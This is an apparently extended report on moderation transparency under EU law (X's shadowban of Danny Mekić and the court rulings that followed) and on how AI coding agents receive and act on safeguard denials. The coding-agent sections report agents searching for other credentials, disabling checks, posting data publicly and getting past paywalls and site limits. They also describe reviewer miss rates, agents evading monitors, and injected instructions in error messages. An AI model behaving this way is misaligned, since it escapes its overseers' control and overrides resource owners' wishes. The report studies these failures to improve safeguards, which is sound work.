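Online platforms must also send their statements to a public database, which the EU opened in September 2023. According to the Act's official text, published by the Council of the EU, the database is meant to allow scrutiny of moderation decisions and help monitor the spread of illegal content. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) call this "automated transparency".

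The first studies found the data plentiful but unreliable. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) compared 353 million records from the database's first 100 days, submitted by the eight largest social media platforms in the EU, with the platforms' own transparency reports. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X (formerly Twitter) had the most inconsistencies. The study attributed the problems to platforms only partly following the database's structure, but also found that the structure did not fully suit what they had to report.

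*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) analysed 156 million statements from a two-month period. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. Differences in rules and content may explain some of that gap, but hardly all of it. Most platforms reported that they detected and decided most cases automatically, while X reported using no automation. In October 2023, an automated system at X hid the account of a Dutch user, Danny Mekić, who later took the company to court.

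Both studies are three years old, and platforms may have improved their reporting since. But some of the database's limits are built in. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the database leaves out the moderated content, so a researcher can check whether a statement is complete but not whether the decision was right. Individual statements stay searchable for six months and downloadable for 18 months. Platforms submit the records themselves, so a restriction that a platform fails to report doesn't appear.

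### Explanations on Reddit

On Reddit, volunteer moderators run thousands of communities, each with its own rules. They remove about a fifth of all posts, often without explanation. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) used this variation to compare people who received explanations with people who did not.

One study sampled 32 million posts, sorted the removal explanations by topic, and used statistical models to relate them to what the same users did afterwards. Many explanations taught people the norms of the community. Users who received one had lower odds of having another post removed later. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for AI providers because they could not have staff explain every block.

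These are observational data, so the explanations may not have caused the improvement. Moderators choose whom to explain things to. Suppose they remove 100 posts by newcomers who misread a rule and 100 by people advertising a product, then explain the removal to 80 of the newcomers and 20 of the advertisers. Suppose also that explanations have no effect, and that 20 percent of newcomers and 60 percent of advertisers break the rules again:

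| Group | Newcomers who reoffend | Advertisers who reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 users with an explanation | 16 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 28% |
| 100 users without one | 4 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 52% |

The explanations would seem to cut repeat offences almost in half even if they had no effect. Researchers can statistically correct for differences they can measure, such as a user's earlier activity, but not for a moderator's hunch that someone meant well. Public data would also wrongly count users who received explanations in private messages as having received none.

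For *"Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?"*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after each had a post removed. Only 18 percent accepted that the removal was appropriate, 37 percent didn't understand why it had happened, and 29 percent expressed some frustration. People who had received an explanation or read the community's rules were more likely to consider the removal fair and to think about posting again. The direction of cause is uncertain, since people who read the rules may already be more inclined to accept them. People who answer a survey may also differ from those who leave Reddit after a removal.

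A later study, *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2024), suggests that explanations also affect people who merely see them. Using 85.5 million posts from two large Reddit communities, the researchers matched users who had seen someone else's removal explained with similar users who had not. Those who had seen an explanation went on to post and interact more. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but like the earlier models, it can only account for what the researchers observed.

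AI users rarely get this benefit, because refusals appear in private conversations. Each engineer who asks about a known malware family has to find out separately that the question triggers a classifier. A provider could publish common false positives and ways to avoid them, as Anthropic does for fields that trigger its "reasoning_extraction" refusals.

### Experiments with warnings and automatic deletion

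Experiments can show whether messages cause changes in behavior, because researchers decide who gets them. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) describes one run on Twitter. When software classified a draft tweet as offensive, users in a randomly chosen group saw a prompt suggesting they reconsider. They cancelled about 9 percent of the prompted tweets and revised another 22 percent. Overall, the prompted group posted 6 percent fewer offensive tweets than the control group, partly because its members wrote fewer of them later.

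Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2021) tested a sterner message in *Short of Suspension*, warning Twitter users who had posted hateful language that their accounts could be suspended. The warnings reduced hateful language for about a week, and those worded to seem legitimate to the recipient worked best. The warnings came from the researchers' own accounts, and a warning from the platform might well have had a stronger effect.

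Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) studied automatic moderation of 412 million Facebook comments in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*. Facebook's software scored each comment and intervened when the score passed a threshold. Comments just above and just below the threshold were nearly alike, so any sharp difference in later behavior probably came from the intervention. Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in threads of up to 20 comments, even by other participants. It also led the comment's author to break rules less and comment less, and the drop in rule-breaking lasted longer. The effects of hiding a comment were small and could have been due to chance. Deletion is both stronger and more noticeable than hiding, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference came from people noticing the deletion.

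These results support telling people about a block, but rewording does less to prevent harm with an AI model than on a social network. An offensive tweet does its harm through its words, so a user who removes the insult has solved the problem, but someone who rewords a request for malware may get the same malware. An AI provider therefore can't count every reworded request that gets through as a success, as Twitter could with revised tweets.

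### Hiding a post without telling its author

A platform *shadowbans* a user when it limits the visibility of their account or posts without telling them. The user can still post and see their own posts, but other people see them less often or can't find them. Shadowbanning is the social media practice most similar to silent degradation, because the service appears to work normally in both cases.

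Platforms have a plausible reason to hide spammers' posts without telling them. Spammers who don't know may carry on posting to nobody, while those who receive a notice know to open another account, and the reasons it gives suggest what to change. Techdirt, a technology blog, criticises Article 17 on these grounds, arguing that the Act makes websites explain themselves to trolls and effectively outlaws shadowbanning, even against malicious users.

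The Act does not require a provider to give a statement for "deceptive high-volume commercial content". The recitals, which explain the law in its opening pages, associate such content with bots and fake accounts. The provider also doesn't have to give a statement if it has no electronic contact details for the user, or if it is carrying out certain orders from public authorities. The commercial exception covers a network of fake accounts selling pills, but not a troll who posts insults by hand. It also would not obviously cover someone who sends an AI model a thousand variations of a request for malware, since those prompts don't advertise anything.

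Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, accepts that explanations can be expensive at this scale and could in theory help spammers and criminals. He suggests that judges might one day exempt trivial restrictions or read the spam exception more broadly, but considers the concern premature while large platforms still leave many users uninformed. This seems right, and keeping a search ban secret does little good anyway, because spammers can detect it by searching for their account from a second one.

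### Mekić v X

Danny Mekić, a legal researcher in Amsterdam, paid for a premium account on X. On 11 October 2023, Mekić shared a news article about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. X's detection system flagged the post, which contained the Dutch word for child pornography, and restricted the whole account. Its posts no longer appeared in search results or in the timelines of people who didn't follow it, and X stopped suggesting the account when others began typing its name.

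Mekić learned of this from other users. After a review, X lifted the restriction on 16 October, but did not tell Mekić that either. Mekić meanwhile wrote to X several times, and the company later relied on three messages as its explanation:

| What a statement must cover | 15 October 2023 | 14 November 2023 | 12 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That X restricted this account | No | No, only that such restrictions can occur | Yes |
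| How far the restriction went | No | No | No |
| Which post caused it | No | No | Yes |
| How to appeal | No | No | No |

The first message was an automatic reply warning that a specialist "may get back to you in select cases". The last came from X's lawyer, 88 days after a five-day restriction.

Mekić sued without a lawyer, using a European procedure for claims of up to €5,000. Mekić sought a ruling that X had broken its contract and acted unlawfully, a proper statement of reasons, a working contact point, an end to the restrictions, and $1.87, the part of the subscription fee that covered the affected days.

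X argued that Article 17 did not apply, because it covers restrictions on specific content and X had restricted an account. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) rejected this on 5 July, because hiding a whole account also hides each post on it. X also argued that writing to every affected user would be disproportionate on such a large platform. The judge replied that X had given no evidence for this, and that large platforms are expected to do more under the Act.

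The court found that X had breached Article 17 but refused to declare the breach in its formal decision. By then Mekić knew the reason for the restriction and had claimed no harm from the breach, so the judge saw no remaining interest in a declaration. The judge also refused to order a statement of reasons, on much the same grounds. Some accounts of the case overlook the refusal to declare the breach. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, writes that the court "declared" the violation, and Leerssen counts the claim among those granted.

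The court did declare that X had broken the contract, and it awarded Mekić the $1.87 and legal costs. It also ordered X to provide a contact point, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay. X's terms let it withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason. The contract claim succeeded partly because the judge held that such a term is unfair to consumers, so X couldn't rely on it.

The ruling left Article 17 with little force in this lawsuit. A company can apparently stay silent, explain its decision only after a user sues, and then avoid a court order because it has explained. Stronger enforcement depends on regulators, who can impose large fines, but the Dutch regulator ACM declined to act on Mekić's complaint in March 2025. Van Bruggen (2026), the Dutch state secretary for justice, explained in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* that ACM may give a case lower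 priority when a civil court is already dealing with it.

### The data protection case and the appeal

Mekić got further with a second lawsuit, brought under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. If software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them, they can also get useful information about the decision's logic and consequences.

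X argued that the decision wasn't automated because people had set the system's parameters. The Amsterdam District Court (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024) disagreed on 4 July because no person had taken part in the decision to restrict this account. It also found the effect significant, because Mekić used the account professionally and a suspected link to child abuse could have serious consequences, such as trouble entering the United States.

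The court faulted X for imposing the restriction without telling Mekić, who could otherwise have objected at the time. It did not object to the restriction itself. The judge ordered X to disclose information about the automated decision, any reputation scores and labels attached to the account, and the entries in Guano, an internal log of every action taken on it. Each day of delay would cost X €4,000. Mekić had not asked for the detection algorithm, and the court noted that the right of access wouldn't have covered it.

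X supplied some information in August 2024, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, but it blacked out large parts of the Guano log as trade secrets and appealed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 14 April 2026, two and a half years after the five-day restriction. Its judges read the full log and considered the deletions section by section. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) describes the result:

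| What X wanted to withhold | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Content labels, such as "not safe for work" | Disclose | X could not explain how showing them to this user would help anyone evade its systems |
| Spam filter labels | Disclose | They were few and partly outdated, and X showed no concrete risk |
| Account security data | Disclose | They added little to what the user already knew |
| Employees' names | Withhold | They are other people's personal data |
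| Exact times of automated actions | Withhold, but give the day | They could show bots how fast the system reacts |

This is a sensible way to handle the conflict between honest users and evaders. The company may keep a detail secret if it can explain how that detail would help an attacker, but a general appeal to security isn't enough. By that standard, an AI provider would have trouble justifying a misuse warning that doesn't identify the request that triggered it, like those some Codex users received. The exception for exact times wouldn't help the provider, because it covers when the system reacted, not when the user sent the request.

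Van Bruggen told the Dutch parliament that the ruling applies existing law to one case and doesn't reinterpret that law. The ruling took effect immediately, but it is up to Mekić to enforce it if X doesn't comply.

A Belgian case suggests that damages can be higher. A court in Ghent found that Meta had failed to disclose its automated decision-making and the logic behind it, according to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*. Leerssen reports that the politician who sued, Tom Vandendriessche, received €27,279.03 because Meta had wrongfully limited his visibility without telling him. That case also rested on data protection law, because the events took place before the Digital Services Act applied.

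### Do these duties reach a refused prompt?

On 31 August 2026, the Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest level of the Act by designating it a very large online search engine, the category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The additional duties apply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, minors and fundamental rights, undergo independent audits, and give researchers access to data. None of these duties gives users the right to an explanation when a prompt is refused.

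The designation also leaves it unclear how the DSA applies to ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million people who use ChatGPT's search function are only some of its EU users, and that the Commission calls the product a "hybrid service". They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would then have to assess. The Commission has not decided whether it does.

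Article 17 would apply only if ChatGPT, or the relevant part of it, is a hosting service. It does store conversations and files for its users, so there is a case for this. But the article also requires one of the four listed restrictions, and a refused prompt fits them badly. The prompt is the information the user provided, and it usually stays visible in the conversation. What the user lacks is the answer, which the model would have written. The table gives a cautious reading of the text, which neither Amsterdam ruling tested on an AI service:

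| What the provider does | Would Article 17 require a statement, if the service counts as hosting? |
|---|---|
| Takes down a conversation the user had published through a link | Probably, since this removes stored content |
| Closes an account because of the user's prompts | Probably, since the article lists account closures |
| Withdraws one model from an account after flagged prompts | Arguably, as a partial suspension of the service |
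| Refuses one prompt | Probably not |
| Secretly weakens one answer | Probably not, although it resembles a shadowban |

The utility's engineer would therefore have a stronger claim to an explanation after losing the account than after the block that first caused trouble. OpenAI and Anthropic let users contest some restrictions, but that doesn't mean the companies are legally required to explain each refusal.

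Consumer law may apply more broadly. The finding that X broke its contract didn't depend on Article 17, and many people also pay a monthly fee for an AI service. A subscriber who chose one model and secretly received another, or received deliberately worse answers, could argue that the company had not delivered what it sold. A term allowing the company to change anything at any time might not protect it. But an AI company may promise less in its terms and advertising than X did, and the utility couldn't use this argument because the rules on unfair terms protect only consumers.

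A secretly weakened answer, like those from Fable 5, would also be harder to prove than a search ban or a demoted post. Anyone can test for a search ban by typing a name into the search box. Leerssen points out that a demoted post is much harder to detect, and that users may have to rely on regulators, auditors and researchers to find such cases.

Under data protection law, a single blocked question would rarely count as a decision with significant effects. Closing a freelance security researcher's account might, because the Amsterdam court gave weight to professional use. The right to a copy of one's data doesn't depend on how serious the effects are. The engineer could ask a provider for any flags or labels linked to them personally, but the utility, as an organisation, has no such right. The provider normally has a month to reply, so the reply may explain the block but won't help contain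 the infection.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about someone, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

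The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the date this right would apply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for these high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. The date makes no difference to the engineer, because blocking a question about malware isn't a decision about a job or a loan. Article 86 also excludes the high-risk category for critical infrastructure, which includes systems used as safety components in the water supply.

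## Coding agents: what happens after an action is blocked

When an action is blocked, a coding agent reads the message and chooses its next step within seconds, often with nobody watching, whereas a social media user who gets a removal notice can spend days deciding whether to complain, edit the post or give up. If the agent's message doesn't identify a safeguard as the cause, the agent may mistake the block for a fault and try to fix it.

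Coding agents already try to work around other obstacles. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent. After an authentication error, one agent began searching for other credentials instead of asking for permission. When a deployment failed a preliminary check, another agent retried it with the check switched off. In a case from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude tried to put a report on a public code-sharing site after the upload to an internal drive failed.

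Developers want coding agents to keep trying after some failures, since an agent that stopped at every error message would finish very little. The agent therefore needs a way to distinguish obstacles it may try to overcome from those it must leave alone.

### A blocked answer and a denied tool call

When a classifier blocks the model's answer, the program that called the model receives a stop reason or an error. Code that a developer wrote in advance may then try a fallback model or leave the step unfinished. The model usually can't respond, because its turn is over.

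When a safeguard denies a model's tool call, such as a request to run a command, the program gives the model the denial in place of the result. The model reads this and carries on with the task.

Suppose the utility's agent has written its detection rule and tries to copy it to the monitoring server, but a safeguard blocks the command because the server isn't on the list of trusted machines. If the agent receives only the message "Command failed", it may treat this as a network fault and start changing connection settings. If the message also explains why the command was blocked, the agent has good grounds to save the rule and ask the engineer.

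Unlike ordinary software, a model can read an explanation, so the wording of a denial can change what the model does next. The program running the agent still needs a code in each denial so it can count denials and stop the agent after too many.

### Claude Code: find a safer path

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command or file edit. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped reading them. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the project without a check, but a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, can run. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026.

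Denials are fairly common. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions included at least one, according to Anthropic.

Claude receives the denial as the result of its tool call, along with an instruction to treat the boundary in good faith by looking for a safer path and not trying to get around the block. Anthropic calls this "deny-and-continue".

The agent can't persuade the classifier with explanations, because the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the explanations because a model can write persuasive excuses for a bad action. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, where an attacker might have planted instructions. If the utility's agent wrote that the server was safe, the classifier wouldn't receive that claim, but it would receive a message from the engineer asking the agent to copy the rule there.

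In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. Agents make a lot of calls, and if mistakes were independent, a task with 200 calls would have a 55 percent chance of at least one false positive. Ending the task at the first denial would stop more than half of such tasks unnecessarily. With deny-and-continue, the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a mistaken block.

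The classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude went further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as having the user's consent.

The explanation for a denial has since become shorter. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, most sessions now show the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", because the classifier rates an action's severity without writing a reason. In some sessions, another classifier model still writes a short explanation. If Claude sees the same fixed text as the user, it knows that a safeguard acted but has to guess whether the problem was the server, the command or a lack of permission. The fixed text also gives a hijacked agent less information about how to get past the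 check.

The user has several ways to correct a mistake:

- add the server to the list of trusted infrastructure
- write a rule that allows the command in future
- mark the denied action for a retry
- state in the next message that they want this exact action

General requests don't count as consent. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's shared history, but asking for that operation by name does. Companies can also set rules that no user request can override.

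The classifier sometimes fails to reach a verdict. Its model may be unavailable, or a separate safety check may refuse the classifier's request. Claude Code still stops the action, but beneath the call it reports a problem with the classifier rather than calling the action unsafe. Without that distinction, the engineer might rewrite a good command because of an outage.

### Codex: a reason and an instruction

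Codex runs commands inside a sandbox that, by default, has no network access and lets the agent write only to its own workspace. When the agent needs to go beyond those limits, it can ask a second agent, the reviewer, for permission. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that the main agent is under pressure to treat approval as an obstacle because its job is to finish the task. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

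After a denial, Codex gives the main agent the reviewer's reason. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the agent is also instructed not to pursue the same outcome indirectly, and to continue only with a "materially safer alternative". Otherwise it must stop and ask the user. This instruction is more precise than "find a safer path" because it bans the outcome as well as the particular command. For example, an agent blocked from copying the rule to the server with one program may not try to copy it with another.

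The instruction works less well when the denial is a mistake. If copying the rule was safe, there may be no materially safer way to do it, and the agent has to wait for the engineer.

The Codex app also shows the user a status such as "Approved", "Denied" or "Timed out". According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it can add a risk level and an assessment of whether the user had authorised the action. The reviewer can allow a high-risk action if the user has clearly asked for it, so an engineer who sees that authorisation was the problem knows to authorise the action explicitly.

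*When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* (2026), a blog post that uses the internal name of Codex's reviewer, reports that Codex gave the same message for a timeout as for a policy denial until a fix in April 2026. Operators debugged their policies when the problem was a slow connection. Codex now reports the two separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. The action still doesn't run after a timeout, but retrying it is reasonable.

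A correctly labelled denial can still be wrong. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, another blog post, reports that a Codex release on 9 July 2026 made the reviewer treat ordinary pushes (uploads of code) to private repositories as data theft. It quotes a release note from four days later in which OpenAI said it had restored the earlier reviewer after "a prompting regression". The note confirms that OpenAI withdrew a change to the reviewer's instructions, but it doesn't mention pushes, so the blog post is the only source for that claim.

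A developer in that position could use the override that OpenAI documents. The user picks a recent denial and approves one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which sees the user's approval but can still deny the action if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. This protects against a careless approval, but it might not have helped if the reviewer's own instructions were at fault.

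Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) also reports that on 29 October Codex's terminal program gained clearer explanations of safety blocks and a choice of safer follow-up prompts. With these prompts, the user doesn't have to guess which rewording is likely to be acceptable.

### When the agent has to stop

Both products limit how often an agent can keep trying after a denial:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's automatic review |
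|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do after a denial | Look for a safer path | Continue with a materially safer alternative, or ask the user |
| Limit on consecutive denials | 3 | 3 |
| Wider limit | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of one turn |
| What happens at the limit | The user has to approve actions again | Codex warns the user and ends the turn |

A turn is the work an agent does in response to one message from the user. In Codex, any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials.

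When a Claude Code agent stops after three denials in a row, it may be misbehaving, or the engineer may have forgotten to list a server. The classifier is likely to block the same unfamiliar server each time, and Anthropic says repeated denials for one destination usually mean that the classifier lacks context. Three unrelated false positives are very unlikely. If errors were independent, an agent doing harmless work would have about one chance in 16 million of hitting three with any three calls. A person can usually tell whether the agent misbehaved or a server was left off the list by looking at the three commands.

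The wider limits work differently in long sessions. Claude Code counts blocked actions over the whole session, so at a rate of 0.4 percent, false positives alone would reach its limit of 20 after about 5,000 tool calls. Codex counts only recent reviews, so old mistakes drop out. But it could miss an agent that slowly and persistently attempts forbidden actions, which a whole-session count would catch.

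The limit also has to work when the user is asleep. If a developer runs Claude Code without an interface, there is no one to ask, so Anthropic designed it to exit. For the utility, this is safe only if another program detects the stop and wakes the engineer. Otherwise the agent could stop at 02:20 with the rule uninstalled, and nobody would know until morning.

Asking a person to approve an action doesn't guarantee a better decision. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after at least 50 earlier requests. They worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so an engineer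 responsible for a water supply, for example, would probably be more careful. The decline is still a good reason to save approval requests for the few cases that need a person.

Anthropic stops the agent entirely after some attempts. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for models aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Advice on a safer path would be little help here because the attempt itself is the problem, and another try would give the model a second chance to escape.

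### Does giving a reason help?

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials. They illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without a review | 9,280 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

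Automatic review reduced the number of requests to leave the sandbox that interrupted someone to three, from the 720 that would have done so without it. The result is impressive for usability, but it doesn't show how much the reviewer's reason for a denial contributed. Every denied agent was also told to look for a safer alternative, and no comparison group received only "Denied". Some agents might have recovered anyway, since a capable model can often guess what was wrong with its own command.

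Anthropic's data on harmful actions is similarly limited because it can't separate the effect of a block from the effect of its wording. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Auto mode's classifier probably prevented some harm by blocking more commands than people do. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work. The comparison still supports using auto mode.

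An experiment could separate the effects of different denial messages by replaying the same tasks and blocking the same actions for four groups of agents. The first group would receive a generic failure message, the second would learn only that a safeguard had acted, the third would also get a reason, and the fourth would get the reason and an instruction about what to do next. The researchers would then count how often each group finished the task safely, asked for help, gave up or reached the forbidden outcome another way.

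The experiment should include both correct and mistaken denials, because the same behaviour can be good after one and bad after the other. The completion rate alone would not show whether giving agents a reason for the denial helped. Suppose it raises task completion from 50 to 70 percent. The extra successes could come from agents that saved the rule and obtained permission, which would be an improvement, or from agents that used the explanation to disguise the same action, which would mean the safeguard had become easier to evade.

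OpenAI monitors for attempts by Codex to game the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues say that stopping the agent after repeated denials serves the same purpose. The reviewer also makes mistakes. It denied 90.3 percent of invented cases in which an agent went too far, and human and automated testers found ways to mislead it. An agent that keeps proposing variations has more chances to get one wrongly approved, whether or not it is trying to.

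### When Claude worked around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) sorts cases of unintended actions by Claude into four categories. In one, instead of stopping at a restriction, Claude got around it to reach data that required credentials or a payment. In another, it got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the cases involved websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered the behaviour much less severe than earlier cybersecurity incidents it had reported.

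The findings show that an agent can keep pursuing its goal after a restriction blocks an action. It's unclear from them whether a clearer message would have changed the outcome. Anthropic left out many details to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems, so outsiders can't compare the message Claude received in each case with what it did next.

Ambiguity explains some cases more plausibly than others. An agent could easily mistake a limit in its own web tool for a technical shortcoming. A request for payment is harder to misunderstand, because it shows that the owner doesn't offer the data to everyone. If Claude understood such a restriction and carried on, the problem was how it weighed the task against the owner's wishes, and better wording might have made little difference. The pressure to finish that Trębacz and colleagues describe in Codex could also produce this behaviour.

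A collection of unintended actions also cannot show how often Claude respects a restriction, because it leaves out the times Claude stopped. Ten cases would be much more alarming if Claude had met 20 restrictions than if it had met 20,000.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. This works whether Claude misunderstood the restrictions or disregarded them, but it prevents legitimate research on the live web. The utility couldn't do the same with an agent that needs current information about malware.

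Even an instruction that Claude has accepted may be lost in a long session, because Claude Code condenses the earlier conversation to save space. Anthropic warns that this can remove a message such as "don't push until I review", after which the classifier can no longer apply that boundary. A denial is also part of the conversation, so an agent might lose it in the same way and try the forbidden action again. A boundary that has to last the whole session belongs in the settings, where Claude Code can enforce it even if the message is gone.

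### Fields for the next step

An agent could avoid some mistakes if the error told it what to do next in a fixed field, as Stripe's advice codes do for merchants. These four instructions would cover most of what can go wrong for the utility's agent:

| Instruction | Example | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The reviewer timed out | Sends the same command once more |
| Wait | A service has reached its rate limit | Tries again after the stated time |
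| Ask the owner | The safeguard doesn't recognise the monitoring server | Saves the rule and wakes the engineer |
| Stop | Company policy bans the action | Leaves the step open and reports it |

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, has added fields of this kind to its structured errors for AI agents, based on RFC 9457. The fields indicate whether to retry, how long to wait and whether the website's owner has to act. An agent that has sent too many requests can then wait, and one that the owner has blocked can stop, without having to interpret a web page written for people.

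Who the "owner" is depends on the block. Cloudflare uses the word to mean whoever runs the website, and the utility's engineer can't change that person's settings. If a command is denied on the utility's own network, the engineer may be the owner. An agent that woke the engineer after every block would do so for many the engineer couldn't lift.

Agents also hand tasks to one another. In the Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard for doing this, a task is "failed" if something went wrong and "rejected" if the receiving agent decided not to do it. Two other states pause the task until the sender supplies more information or logs in. If the utility's agent asked a specialist agent to analyse the malware, it might try again after "failed", but "rejected" would be a reason to ask another agent or wake the engineer.

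An agent may return "rejected" because a safeguard stepped in or because it isn't equipped to do the work. The receiving agent can add a message, but from the state alone the utility can't tell whether to prove its eligibility or find a better-qualified agent. It could tell if the state came with a policy code.

Fixed values are also safer than written advice when an error comes from outside the company. A hostile website could return an error telling the agent to upload its files somewhere "to restore access", and a model that follows instructions in error messages might do it. A field that can contain only "retry", "wait", "ask" or "stop" cannot carry such an instruction. At worst, a hostile site could use it to waste the agent's time or make it give up.

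## Independent tests and audit logs: recording what was blocked

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, independent testers ran it on their benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) and found that its safeguards stepped in on many tasks. The testers chose different ways to score tasks that Fable 5 had refused or that Claude Opus 4.8 had answered in its place, and these choices drastically changed some scores.

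Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its launch, sending refused requests to Opus 4.8 and counting the answers towards Fable 5's score. This happened in about 8 percent of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. Vals AI also used this fallback but published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

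Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) makes the same comparison for the next version, treating any task in which a fallback model helped as a failure:

| Model and test | Score with fallback | Score if those tasks count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5, Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1, Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
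| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

The safeguards hardly changed Fable 5's score on the Vals Index because the index covers many kinds of work, most of which were unaffected. A biologist who chose the model based on that score would have been badly misled about how useful it was for biology.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it did alone, and that the pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. Separating the two groups required searching the logs, because Claude Code recorded each switch as a separate event and not in the answer itself.

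### Three scores from the same answers

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and a model solves 80, fails 10 and refuses 10. Its score depends on what the tester does with the refusals:

| Treatment of the 10 refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 80 ÷ 100 | 80% |
| Leave them out | 80 ÷ 90 | 88.9% |
| Send them to a fallback model, which solves 6 | 86 ÷ 100 | 86% |

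A rival that solved 85 items and refused none would beat this model under the first method and lose under the other two.

The first score suits a developer who doesn't use fallback, and the third suits one who does. The second reflects the model's underlying ability only if the model would have solved the refused items as often as the others. If it had answered all ten, its score could have been anything from 80 to 90 percent.

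The three scores differ widely on SRE Bench, where fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The published percentages work out to 60 solved tasks, 28 of them by Fable 5.1 alone. The same runs could therefore be scored at 23 percent (all 60 solved tasks), 11 percent (only the 28 that Fable 5.1 solved alone) or 42 percent (those 28 out of the 67 unassisted tasks). The 11 percent score is probably too low, since Fable 5.1 may have done most of the work on some assisted tasks. The 42 percent score may be too high, because the tasks that set off a safeguard could also be the harder ones.

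Leaving out refusals can also change which model scores higher. Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, gave Fable 5 a score of 92.9 and Opus 4.8 a score of 92.0 on the 917 tasks that both completed. Tessl disclosed that it had excluded 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. Counting those tasks as zero for Fable 5 would lower its score to about 90.3, and Opus 4.8 would then score higher if it averaged at least 32 points on them.

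Testers can avoid most of this trouble by publishing the counts: 80 solved, 10 failed, and 10 refused, of which the fallback solved 6. Readers can then work out whichever score they need.

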